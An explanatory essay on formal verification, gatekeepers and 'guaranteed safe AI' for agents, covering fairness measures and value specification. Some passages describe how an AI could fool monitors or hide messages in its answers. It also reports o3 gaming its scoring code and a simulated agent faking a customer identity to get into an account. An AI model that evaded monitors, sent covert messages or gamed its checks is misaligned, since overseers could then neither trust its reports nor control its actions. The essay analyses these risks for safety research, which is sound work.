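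Harm often comes from a combination of actions, though. An agent may be allowed to read patients' files and send emails, but it should not email a file to a stranger. To prevent this, the gatekeeper has to keep track of what the agent has read or inspect what it is sending. Blocking an action can also do harm. If an agent cancels a patient's old prescription and the gatekeeper then blocks the new one because the dose is too high, the patient is left with neither, even though each decision followed the rules. Making the gatekeeper deterministic doesn't help, because that only means it would make the same decisions again.

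The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates such checks as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but finds that their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. One system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and needed only milliseconds for each rule. Another, AgentProof, checks a fixed workflow before the agent starts, and 55% of the 18 workflows it checked broke a rule requiring human approval. It can't do this for agents that plan as they go along, as most now do. All these systems also need someone to translate the rules correctly into formal language, which language models often fail to do.

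### Safe actions and safe tasks

The survey's most striking finding, that blocking most unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead to agents completing tasks safely, rests on one experiment. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small models act as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop in 2,970 simulated conversations. The agents had to follow rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. In one arrangement, a verifier given these rules checked each action before it was carried out. It intercepted 94% of the rule-breaking actions by one of the models in the shop.

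| Model and setting | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In most of the violations, the agent invented details. In one conversation, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, so the agent got into an account without knowing whose it was, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

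Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, and with it the rate stayed the same or rose slightly, so the experiment doesn't support the survey's claim that enforcement reduces safe completion. The John Doe case comes from the arrangement with no verifier, so it doesn't support the survey's suggestion that agents invented identities because the verifier had blocked the proper route. The experiment does show that a high rate of blocked actions can go together with almost no safe results. The agents usually didn't know what to do after a refusal. In one case, though, after the verifier blocked a change to a flight, the agent apologised, asked for the customer's passport number or email address, and completed the task safely.

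The experiment is also a poor test of deterministic guardrails, because the verifier was the same language model with different instructions. Sah and colleagues propose checking identifiers instead with an ordinary program that rejects any that didn't appear earlier in the session. That rule would probably have stopped John Doe. The survey gives the finding its lowest certainty rating because nobody has repeated the experiment and it covers a narrow set of tasks. A separate benchmark found a similar result, with its best agent completing fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety rules.

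Enforcing rules doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Agent-C checks the rules while the model is writing its next action, and steers the model towards a compliant action instead of just refusing. In tests in similar settings, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task-completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Full compliance didn't guarantee that the agent would complete its task, because the rules only prevented forbidden actions.

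## Can a proof about a model of the world protect the world itself?

A proof about a model of the world can protect people if the model allows for everything that could happen to them. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to build such models by leaving room for whatever nobody knows. This may work for power grids and supply chains. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the threats that worry people most, and leading supporters have narrowed their aims since 2023.

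### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A gatekeeper can keep an agent within a budget because the budget is a number inside the computer, but whether a dose harms a patient depends on the patient's body. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to bring such physical effects into the proof. It describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

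For the hospital's dosing program, the world model would describe how a body absorbs and clears the drug. The specification might require the amount in the blood to stay below a toxic level. With this model, a verifier can relate the program's input to the outcome for the patient, whereas the earlier proof that the dose never exceeds the table's limit related the input only to the program's output.

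People often don't know the exact odds of an outcome, so the world model may contain many probability distributions instead of one. If 𝒲 is the set of distributions and δ the highest acceptable risk, a typical guarantee for an action a is

P(harm | a) ≤ δ for every P in 𝒲.

The same technique covers human behaviour that nobody can predict. For example, the model could include the possibilities that a nurse gives a dose on time, late or twice, and the verifier would have to show that the patient is safe in each case.

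The verifier can check the dose itself, so nobody has to understand the AI that proposed it. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be the easier task, and they point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

They think testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

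### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
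| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 needs no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator would be rigorous, but nobody would understand the simulator. Developers can also mix levels within one system, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

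### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made bolder claims in *Provably safe systems*, which they subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

Their basic tool is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it will meet a specification when run. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and run only code with a valid one. "Provable contracts" would extend this to physical actions. They resemble smart contracts but would control equipment such as drones, laboratory machines and AI chip factories.

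Tegmark and Omohundro propose training a neural network on a task and then having AI rewrite what the network learned as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. People would write the specification with AI's help and rely on a proof checker that can be as short as 300 lines.

Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples are modest and precise. A chip could stop working after a set date or outside a permitted area, or it could need a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could withhold to turn it off. But they also suggest that people could make sure an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons by running only versions that provably obey those rules. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

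That is true of mathematics, but a proof about a machine rules out actions only in a description of the machine, as the timing leaks outside seL4's proof show. Tegmark and Omohundro know that physical attacks can exploit what a description leaves out. They mention one in which a hidden component on a chip slowly stores charge until it lets an attacker in. Their list of unsolved problems includes limiting the error when a formal model stands in for a physical device.

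Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, which a powerful AI may find.

A "model" in this theorem is any mathematical structure that fits the axioms. If a property has no proof, it fails in at least one such structure, but that structure may not be the real machine. For example, axioms that state only that a door has a lock fit both a locked door and an unlocked one, so nobody can prove from them that the door is locked, even if the real door is. If the axioms fix every bit of a computer and every rule of its operation, they leave only one possibility, so a property with no proof does fail in the real machine.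 But nobody has described the people around the computer that completely.

### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes and answers the most detailed criticism of these proposals, by Andrew Dickson. Ammann is one of the authors of the 2024 position paper. Dickson makes five main objections:

- Proofs are about symbols. At best they apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, just as the proof about the Perseverance lander covered its software but not its landing.
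- The most serious threats are too complex to model, because they depend on human bodies, minds and societies.
- Even a perfect model needs detailed data about the starting conditions, which nobody has.
- AI may speed up the writing of proofs, but modelling and specification are harder. If they require superintelligent AI, help will come too late.
- Nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one that the proof describes.

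Dickson also expects any guarantees about physical systems to cover only short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that its supporters claim too much for it in AI. Model weights are too numerous to reason about, and a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers proves nothing about what the computer does. Adding a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

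Ammann agrees that the weights are intractable but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on proofs about them. The complaint that this moves the problem to the world model is harder to answer. Moving a problem is progress if that makes it easier to solve, as it does in chess, where the rules can be written down exactly. People can read and criticise an explicit world model, but not assumptions buried in a network's training data. Whether they can also make the model accurate enough depends on what it describes.

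### True but not exact

Ammann accepts that every guarantee of this kind is about a model and that no model is perfect. Her main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45.

Let R be the set of things that could really happen after an action, M the set that the model allows, and S the set that is safe. A verifier can prove that M ⊆ S, meaning that everything the model allows is safe. If the model leaves out nothing that could really happen, then R ⊆ M, and so

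R ⊆ M ⊆ S.

Applying a proof about a model to the world requires the bridging premise that everything that can happen in the world (R) is also possible in the model (M), written R ⊆ M. Engineers call a model that meets this condition a sound overapproximation. It is sound because it leaves out no real possibility, and an overapproximation because it may include things that could never happen. No proof about the model can establish that R ⊆ M.

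This caution would make the hospital undertreat some patients. Without a column for kidney function, a sound dose table would have to limit everyone of the same age and weight to the 400 milligrams that the patient with kidney disease can safely take, or less if some patients tolerate even less. A healthy patient who needs 800 milligrams would then get at most half the right dose. Adding a kidney column would let the hospital treat both patients properly, because it would shrink M without leaving out anything real.

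A model that allows any outcome is always sound, but no drug could be proved safe in it. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can build a model cautious enough to be sound and precise enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible".

The same reply weakens Dickson's objection about starting conditions. The hospital doesn't need to know a patient's exact kidney function, only a range that certainly contains it. But someone still has to measure or estimate that range. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

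Ammann's example of a successful simplified model is the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers represented with three extra springs. The model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified a limit on the model's error. So the example shows that a rough model can be useful without showing that it is sound.

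Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't show that the kind of model a verifier needs is possible, because the AI's knowledge might be stored in its weights in a form people can't check. The AI could also do serious harm by accident, without an accurate model.

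Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite such closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that narrow uses can still reduce large risks, for instance by protecting the power grid from attack.

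### Fallback controllers and short horizons

The second layer of protection is a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with sensor readings. If they differ, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the AI off may not be safe, for example in a moving self-driving car.

Ammann describes a version in which the verifier never has to show that the AI will behave well for long. It checks only that the backup could still rescue the situation after the AI's next move. Imagine a pump that gives a drug continuously. Let c be the amount in the patient's blood, with a safe limit of 10 units, and a the amount that the AI wants to add in the next minute. The backup stops the pump, but up to one more unit can still flow from the tube. The verifier therefore allows the AI's action only if

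c + a + 1 ≤ 10.

If c is 7, the AI may add 2 units. If it tries to add 3, the backup takes over and the amount in the blood rises to 8 at most. Every permitted action leaves room for the backup, so the limit holds for as long as the pump runs. But the one-unit figure is part of a world model, and if a kinked tube releases three units at once, the patient may get too much. The method also needs a safe state to return to, and a backup controller can't restore one after an agent has emailed a patient's file to a stranger.

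This design partly answers Dickson's point about short periods, since a series of brief guarantees can add up to a long one. The errors in the model add up too, though. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, then it is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 1,000, this is 99% for ten steps, 90% for 100 and only 37% for 1,000. Renewing a ten-step guarantee 100 times doesn't avoid the problem, because the patient still goes through 1,000 steps. Renewing helps only if someone notices errors along the way and corrects the model, or if the backup takes over in time.

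The formula also requires ε to hold for the plan the AI actually chooses. An AI that searches millions of plans for the one that looks best in the model may pick a plan because the model is wrong about it. Engineers who estimated ε from ordinary plans would then be too optimistic.

### Does monitoring concede the objection?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but adds that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection would be decisive against an unconditional guarantee, but Dalrymple and colleagues define a conditional one, which says that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Monitoring can reveal signs that the world model is wrong, so it is consistent to want both monitoring and a guarantee.

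Monitoring does concede that the proof can't establish safety by itself. Let δ be the proved limit on the risk when the model is right. Let μ be the probability that the model is wrong, and m the chance that harm then occurs despite the monitor and the backup. The total risk is at most

δ + μm.

Suppose that δ is one in a million, μ is 1% and m is 10%. The total risk is then at most about one in 1,000, a thousand times the proved figure. Almost all of that limit comes from μ and m, which engineers have to estimate from experience. A better monitor could therefore lower the limit far more than a better proof, which would hardly change it.

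A monitor can also respond only to what its sensors measure. If a drug slowly damages a patient's hearing, every reading from the pump may look normal for weeks. And if the AI understands the monitor, it may be able to cause harm that doesn't show up in the readings.

One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI sees it as adding layers of imperfect protection, and argues that this makes "guaranteed" the wrong name. The name fits the conditional claim, but a hospital that leaves out the condition will mislead its patients.

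### Answers that leave the AI no choice

An AI might hide a message in an answer that passes every check. If many face mask designs meet the specification, for example, its choice among them could encode the message. With k acceptable answers and the option of refusing, each choice carries at most log₂(k + 1) bits of information, which is about ten bits for 1,000 designs and one bit for a single design. Ammann therefore suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one, or at least limiting how much information the choice can carry.

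Dalrymple explained how this might work in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. People would add perhaps 50 tie-breakers to the specification, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, until only one design was left. He estimates that tasks with unique answers of this kind generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

The one-bit limit applies to each question, so an AI that is asked thousands of questions could still send a message through its choice of which to refuse. A commenter on Ammann's reply adds that the AI's response time might carry information too.

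A unique answer can also be a bad one. Dalrymple says that an AI can do no harm if it can only give the unique answer or none. But if people ask for the cheapest mask that filters 95% of particles and forget to mention skin irritation, the one design that meets the specification may give its users a rash, even though the AI had no chance to deceive anyone.

### Help from AI and the machine in front of you

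When Ammann replied to Dickson, AI success rates on one formal proof benchmark had already risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since gone much further, as Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. AI can also verify software. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter by Ammann, cites a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another. People had earlier needed about 27 years of combined work to verify the seL4 kernel.

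So Ammann was right that help with proofs would come soon. But Dickson's objection was mainly about modelling and specification, and the evidence on those still favours him. In the same letter, Ammann writes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". She hopes that AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, while human experts keep control of what goes into it. The experts' work could be enormous. Dalrymple imagines many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing a formal account of what science knows about the Earth. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves worried that turning an AI's knowledge into readable code might require AGI, and that by then it might be too late.

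Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof belongs to a particular machine. The commitments and attestation reports described earlier could connect a running system to the one that somebody verified, but the hardware remains a weak point. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme that Ammann now directs, still lists as an open problem how outsiders can know that a proof is about "the system in question, and not some other system". Dickson and Ammann largely agree on this point.

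### The DNA-synthesis example

Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA to order, and a malicious user or AI might try to make something dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI systems should produce only biological designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a more cautious version, in which an AI would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to check that each sequence's risk stayed below a conservative limit.

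Hatfield-Dodds responded that the 2023 proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. According to Ammann, Dickson argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body, molecule by molecule.

Ammann answers with a sound overapproximation. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a checker could reject any sequence that encodes a protein that might help a virus get in, without predicting how ill anyone would become. This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, although she says her wider plan for biological defence is still beyond current technology.

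Ammann acknowledges that the check would rule out some gene therapies, many of which work by getting into cells, and it would flag some medicines too. To reduce this problem, she would prepare antibodies against each suspicious protein in advance and forbid only the sequences for which no antibody could be found. The check would also miss poisons and diseases of crops and livestock, because it covers only viruses that infect people. Dalrymple and colleagues had wanted their specification to cover toxic substances as well.

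In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board to draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. He says they never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier phrase "provably safe for humans", but a list is far more practical, because a computer can compare a sequence with it exactly. Scientists who invented a new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval.

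By 2026 Dalrymple had moved further from the original idea. He told The Cognitive Revolution that instead of trying to verify that a genetic code isn't a virus, he would verify that an automated factory can make only protective equipment, such as masks, and use such factories to prepare for an outbreak.

| Proposal | What the check would establish | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
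| Tegmark and Omohundro's proof of safety | The sequence is harmless in a model of human biology | The model includes every way in which it could do harm |
| Ammann's cell-entry check | In a model of how proteins interact, nothing in the sequence helps a virus enter human cells | The model misses no such protein, and other safeguards deal with other harms |
| Omohundro's approved list | The sequence is on the list | The board approved only safe sequences |
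| Dalrymple's factory | The factory makes only masks | The masks work and reach people in time |

The checks further down the table are more feasible but establish less about whether DNA is dangerous. With the approved list, biologists make that judgement and the proof only enforces it, while with the factory nobody judges the DNA at all.

### Stated and missing premises

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee "relative to the world model". This is not a category error, because they state the premise on which the whole guarantee depends, and critics can attack it directly. More recently, Dalrymple has similarly said that he wants proofs that a disaster is improbable "if science is true", and he admits that this premise would take a huge effort to write down.

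In one passage, Tegmark and Omohundro write of provable contracts that "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". As it stands, this is a category error, because it treats a property of a formal description as a property of a physical device. The claim also needs the premise that the description's errors are small and known. Elsewhere the paper leaves that premise as a problem for future research, so the guarantee doesn't exist yet.

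Omohundro later claimed that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This is a prediction about what attackers will find, not a category error. The record of buggy software gives it some support, but the completeness theorem doesn't support it, for the reason given above.

Dickson is right that proofs apply to representations. But, as with Fetzer's objection to program verification, how far we can rely on a proof depends on how well people have tested the link between the representation and the thing it represents. Engineers have tested that link for steel under load far more thoroughly than anyone has for the effects of an unfamiliar protein on a human body.

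### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

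In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled a round of funding for specialised AI that would use its tools. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, and he thought he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into developing the tools, which help people and AI systems write models, specifications and proofs.

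The May 2026 plan gives another reason for the change. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to offer a safer alternative to general chatbots, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

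Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in early 2026, after almost three years in charge, according to ARIA (2026), and became a technical adviser. He now describes the goal as getting useful work out of an AI that may be unsafe. He compares the AI to uranium, which engineers keep inside a strong container while they use its energy. The AI would produce a piece of software and a proof about it, and only the software would leave the container. The 2024 paper already did not require anyone to understand the AI itself. Dalrymple's political outlook has changed more. He had assumed that every country with enough computing power would adopt such methods, but he no longer thinks so, partly because of China's efforts to build its own chip-making machines.

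Dalrymple now expects some dangerous AI systems to escape control and many well-behaved ones to help defend against them, using formal tools to prove things to one another. His hope depends on most advanced AI turning out to be well behaved, which the tools can't verify. He bases this premise largely on his own long conversations with AI models, and says he can't pass that evidence on to others.

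Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than medicine does, because much of a program's environment consists of other programs, which engineers can describe exactly. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software for containing AI agents and code used by millions of Android devices. According to Ammann's letter, the teams work in eight-week cycles, and in every cycle an independent group attacks what they have built. The attackers don't have to accept the proofs' assumptions, so they may find where those assumptions are wrong.

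## Can harm, fairness or honesty be written as a specification?

People can write parts of harm, fairness and honesty as a specification. A computer can check that a drug level stays below a limit, or that a test detects the same share of cases in two groups. But no proof can show that such a rule captures what people mean by harm or fairness. Even in mathematics, where no values are in dispute, a formal statement can differ from what its writer meant. And an AI that searches hard for the highest-scoring answer is likely to find cases where the rule doesn't serve its purpose.

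### Formal rules, informal rules and no rules

People may be able to write some values in a language a computer can check. Others may allow only informal rules, which people can apply but a verifier can't. Still others may not fit any set of rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested running only versions of an AGI that provably never lie. A proof checker can't enforce that without a formal definition of lying, so their proposal assumes that one can be written. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious, and treat a full account of what people might want as the most ambitious of several options.

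The second view fits the way most professions handle values. A doctor must take reasonable care, and courts decide case by case what that requires. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to principles in ordinary language. Ammann wants formal specifications for power grids, but writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that natural language seems too open for anyone to specify a chatbot's safety formally.

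The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a version of the third view called moral particularism, arguing that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another, so no list of principles settles what to do. For example, the truth of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but not when a doctor is repeating a patient's secret. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the narrower claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale, so some conflicts between them can't be resolved without losing something important. That would rule out a complete ranking of outcomes, but not a partial rule such as a ban on torture.

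Each view may be right about a different value, or about a different part of the same one. Formal rules are well suited to preventing overdoses, but deciding whether a leaflet misleads patients probably takes informal judgement.

### Three measures of fairness, of which a test can meet two

Suppose a hospital screens two groups of 100 patients each for an infection and isolates everyone the test flags. In group A, 50 patients are infected, and in group B, 20 are. In each group, the test flags 80% of the infected patients, and 80% of the patients it flags are infected. By both measures, the test seems to treat the groups alike.

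In group A, the test finds 40 infected patients. They make up 80% of those it flags, so it flags 50 people, of whom 10 are healthy. Since group A has 50 healthy patients, the hospital isolates 20% of them unnecessarily. In group B, the test finds 16 infected patients and flags 20 people, so only four of the 80 healthy patients, or 5%, are isolated. A healthy patient in group A is therefore four times as likely to spend a week in isolation because of a false positive.

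Better engineering can't remove this difference unless it removes false alarms altogether. Let p be the share of a group with the infection, t the share of infected patients that the test finds, and v the share of flagged patients who are infected. The test correctly flags a fraction tp of the group. It flags tp/v in total, so it wrongly flags tp(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the healthy fraction, 1 − p, gives

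false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless v is 1 or the test finds nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no tests in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the groups have equal infection rates or the scores predict perfectly, a given score can't correspond to the same chance of infection in both groups while the average scores of infected patients and of healthy patients each match across the groups.

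The hospital can have any two of the three measures equal:

| What is equal | Infected patients found | Flagged patients who are infected | Healthy patients isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two measures | A 80%, B 80% | A 80%, B 80% | A 20%, B 5% |
| First and third | A 80%, B 80% | A 80%, B 50% | A 20%, B 20% |
| Last two | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 80% | A 5%, B 5% |

A proof could show that a test meets any one row of this table for these patients, but no proof can show which row fairness requires. If the infection is deadly and treatable, the hospital has good reason to care most about finding it. If the infection is mild and isolation is miserable, false alarms matter more. Strict equality also does harm, because the second row isolates 12 more healthy people in group B than the first and helps nobody in group A.

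A company that met one of these measures might advertise its test as "provably fair". This confuses meeting a specification with serving a value, which is a category error. The company could avoid the error by stating the bridging premise that this measure is the one that matters for this infection and these patients. People could then dispute the premise, which might also be wrong for factual reasons. For instance, if doctors look for the infection more often in group A, the records may exaggerate the difference between the groups.

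### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Fairness is hard to specify partly because people disagree about it. But even mathematicians, who agree on what their terms mean, have trouble making a formal statement match the intended one.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written with Claude, as more than 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that, apart from a known family, every input at which the zeta function equals zero lies on a particular line. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a near miss in an early formal version of the hypothesis. The zeta function becomes infinite at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there, which nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false, because 1 is not on the line, and an AI could have "disproved" the Riemann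 Hypothesis with a valid proof. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement explicitly excludes 1.

Experts had written and corrected the statement of the theorem before Alpöge proved it. Within a day of the proof's release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library used two independent tools to confirm that he had proved exactly that statement. Fukui concludes that a theorem deserves more scrutiny when the author of the proof also wrote its statement.

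The formal statements in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists needed expert review. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on November 3 that they were checking whether its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim had been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The announced result was still right, and OpenAI's submission passed stronger tests that the committee wrote.

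A formal theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. "The dose is safe for every patient who weighs both more and less than 50 kilograms" is true because no such patient exists. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how one team guarded against this after language-model agents had written all the Lean code for a theorem used in a famous result about quantum computation. The team worked with an author of the original paper to check the theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic terms, for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

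Less careful projects contain many mismatches. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a standard benchmark of 488 competition problems and found that the formal and ordinary-language versions differed for more than half of them. In some cases the formal version was easier.

Rules for AI agents usually start in ordinary language too, and a translation can be grammatical while saying something else. A hospital might require that a doctor has seen every patient. In symbols, the intended rule is

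∀p ∃d Seen(d, p),

meaning that for each patient p there is some doctor d who has seen them. Swapping the first two parts gives

∃d ∀p Seen(d, p),

which requires one doctor to have seen everybody. A computer accepts both as well-formed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which language models translated descriptions into a formal language for planning problems. Most of the results had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. That is a single benchmark, and the survey gives seven of its nine main findings its lowest certainty rating, so the figure may not hold for newer models or other kinds of rule.

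A failed attempt to formalise something can still be useful. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A magic square is a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. A reviewer doubted the argument and suggested formalising it in Lean. Writing out the last step forced Fukui to state a claim that the manuscript relied on but never proved, which was that a formula that isn't the square of another formula never produces a square number. The claim is false, because t² + 1 isn't the square of another formula but equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. A hospital that tries to formalise "do no harm" might similarly discover that it has never decided how much hearing loss is acceptable when curing an infection.

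### Why a hard search finds a small gap

A rule that matches its purpose in almost every case can still fail badly when an AI looks for the case that scores best. Imagine that a hospital asks an AI for the pain-relief schedule that leads to the fewest complaints. In nearly all schedules, fewer complaints mean less pain. But one schedule in 10,000 sedates patients so deeply that they can't complain, and so gets a perfect score. If the AI draws n schedules at random and picks the best, the chance that it picks heavy sedation is

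1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Schedules searched | Chance that the AI picks heavy sedation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The rule is the same in every row. A hospital that tested the rule with a weak AI would probably see good results, then get a terrible one after buying a stronger AI. Proving that the AI follows the rule wouldn't help, because the sedation schedule really does minimise complaints. Training can have the same effect as searching, since it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

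METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes gamed the scoring of its tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. On a larger set of tasks where it usually couldn't see how it would be scored, it did so in eight of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). The two sets differ in other ways, so the visible scoring code may not explain the whole gap. In one attempt, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. These answers suggest that a model can recognise the purpose of a rule and still exploit the rule.

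### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification of human values is enough to keep an AI aligned with them as it grows more capable and independent. The argument combines three philosophical problems:

- David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Developers train models on records of which answers people preferred, but a person may prefer an answer on principle, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same.
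- If Berlin is right that values have no common scale, then no single score can represent them all.
- An AI's own use can change what the words in its specification mean. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem.

Consent illustrates the last problem. Suppose developers take it to mean a user's explicit approval. The AI then becomes part of people's lives and learns to win their trust, because trusting users are easier to help. Some users now approve things they would otherwise have refused. The AI still obtains explicit approval, but the developers never had to ask whether approval counts when the AI has cultivated the trust behind it.

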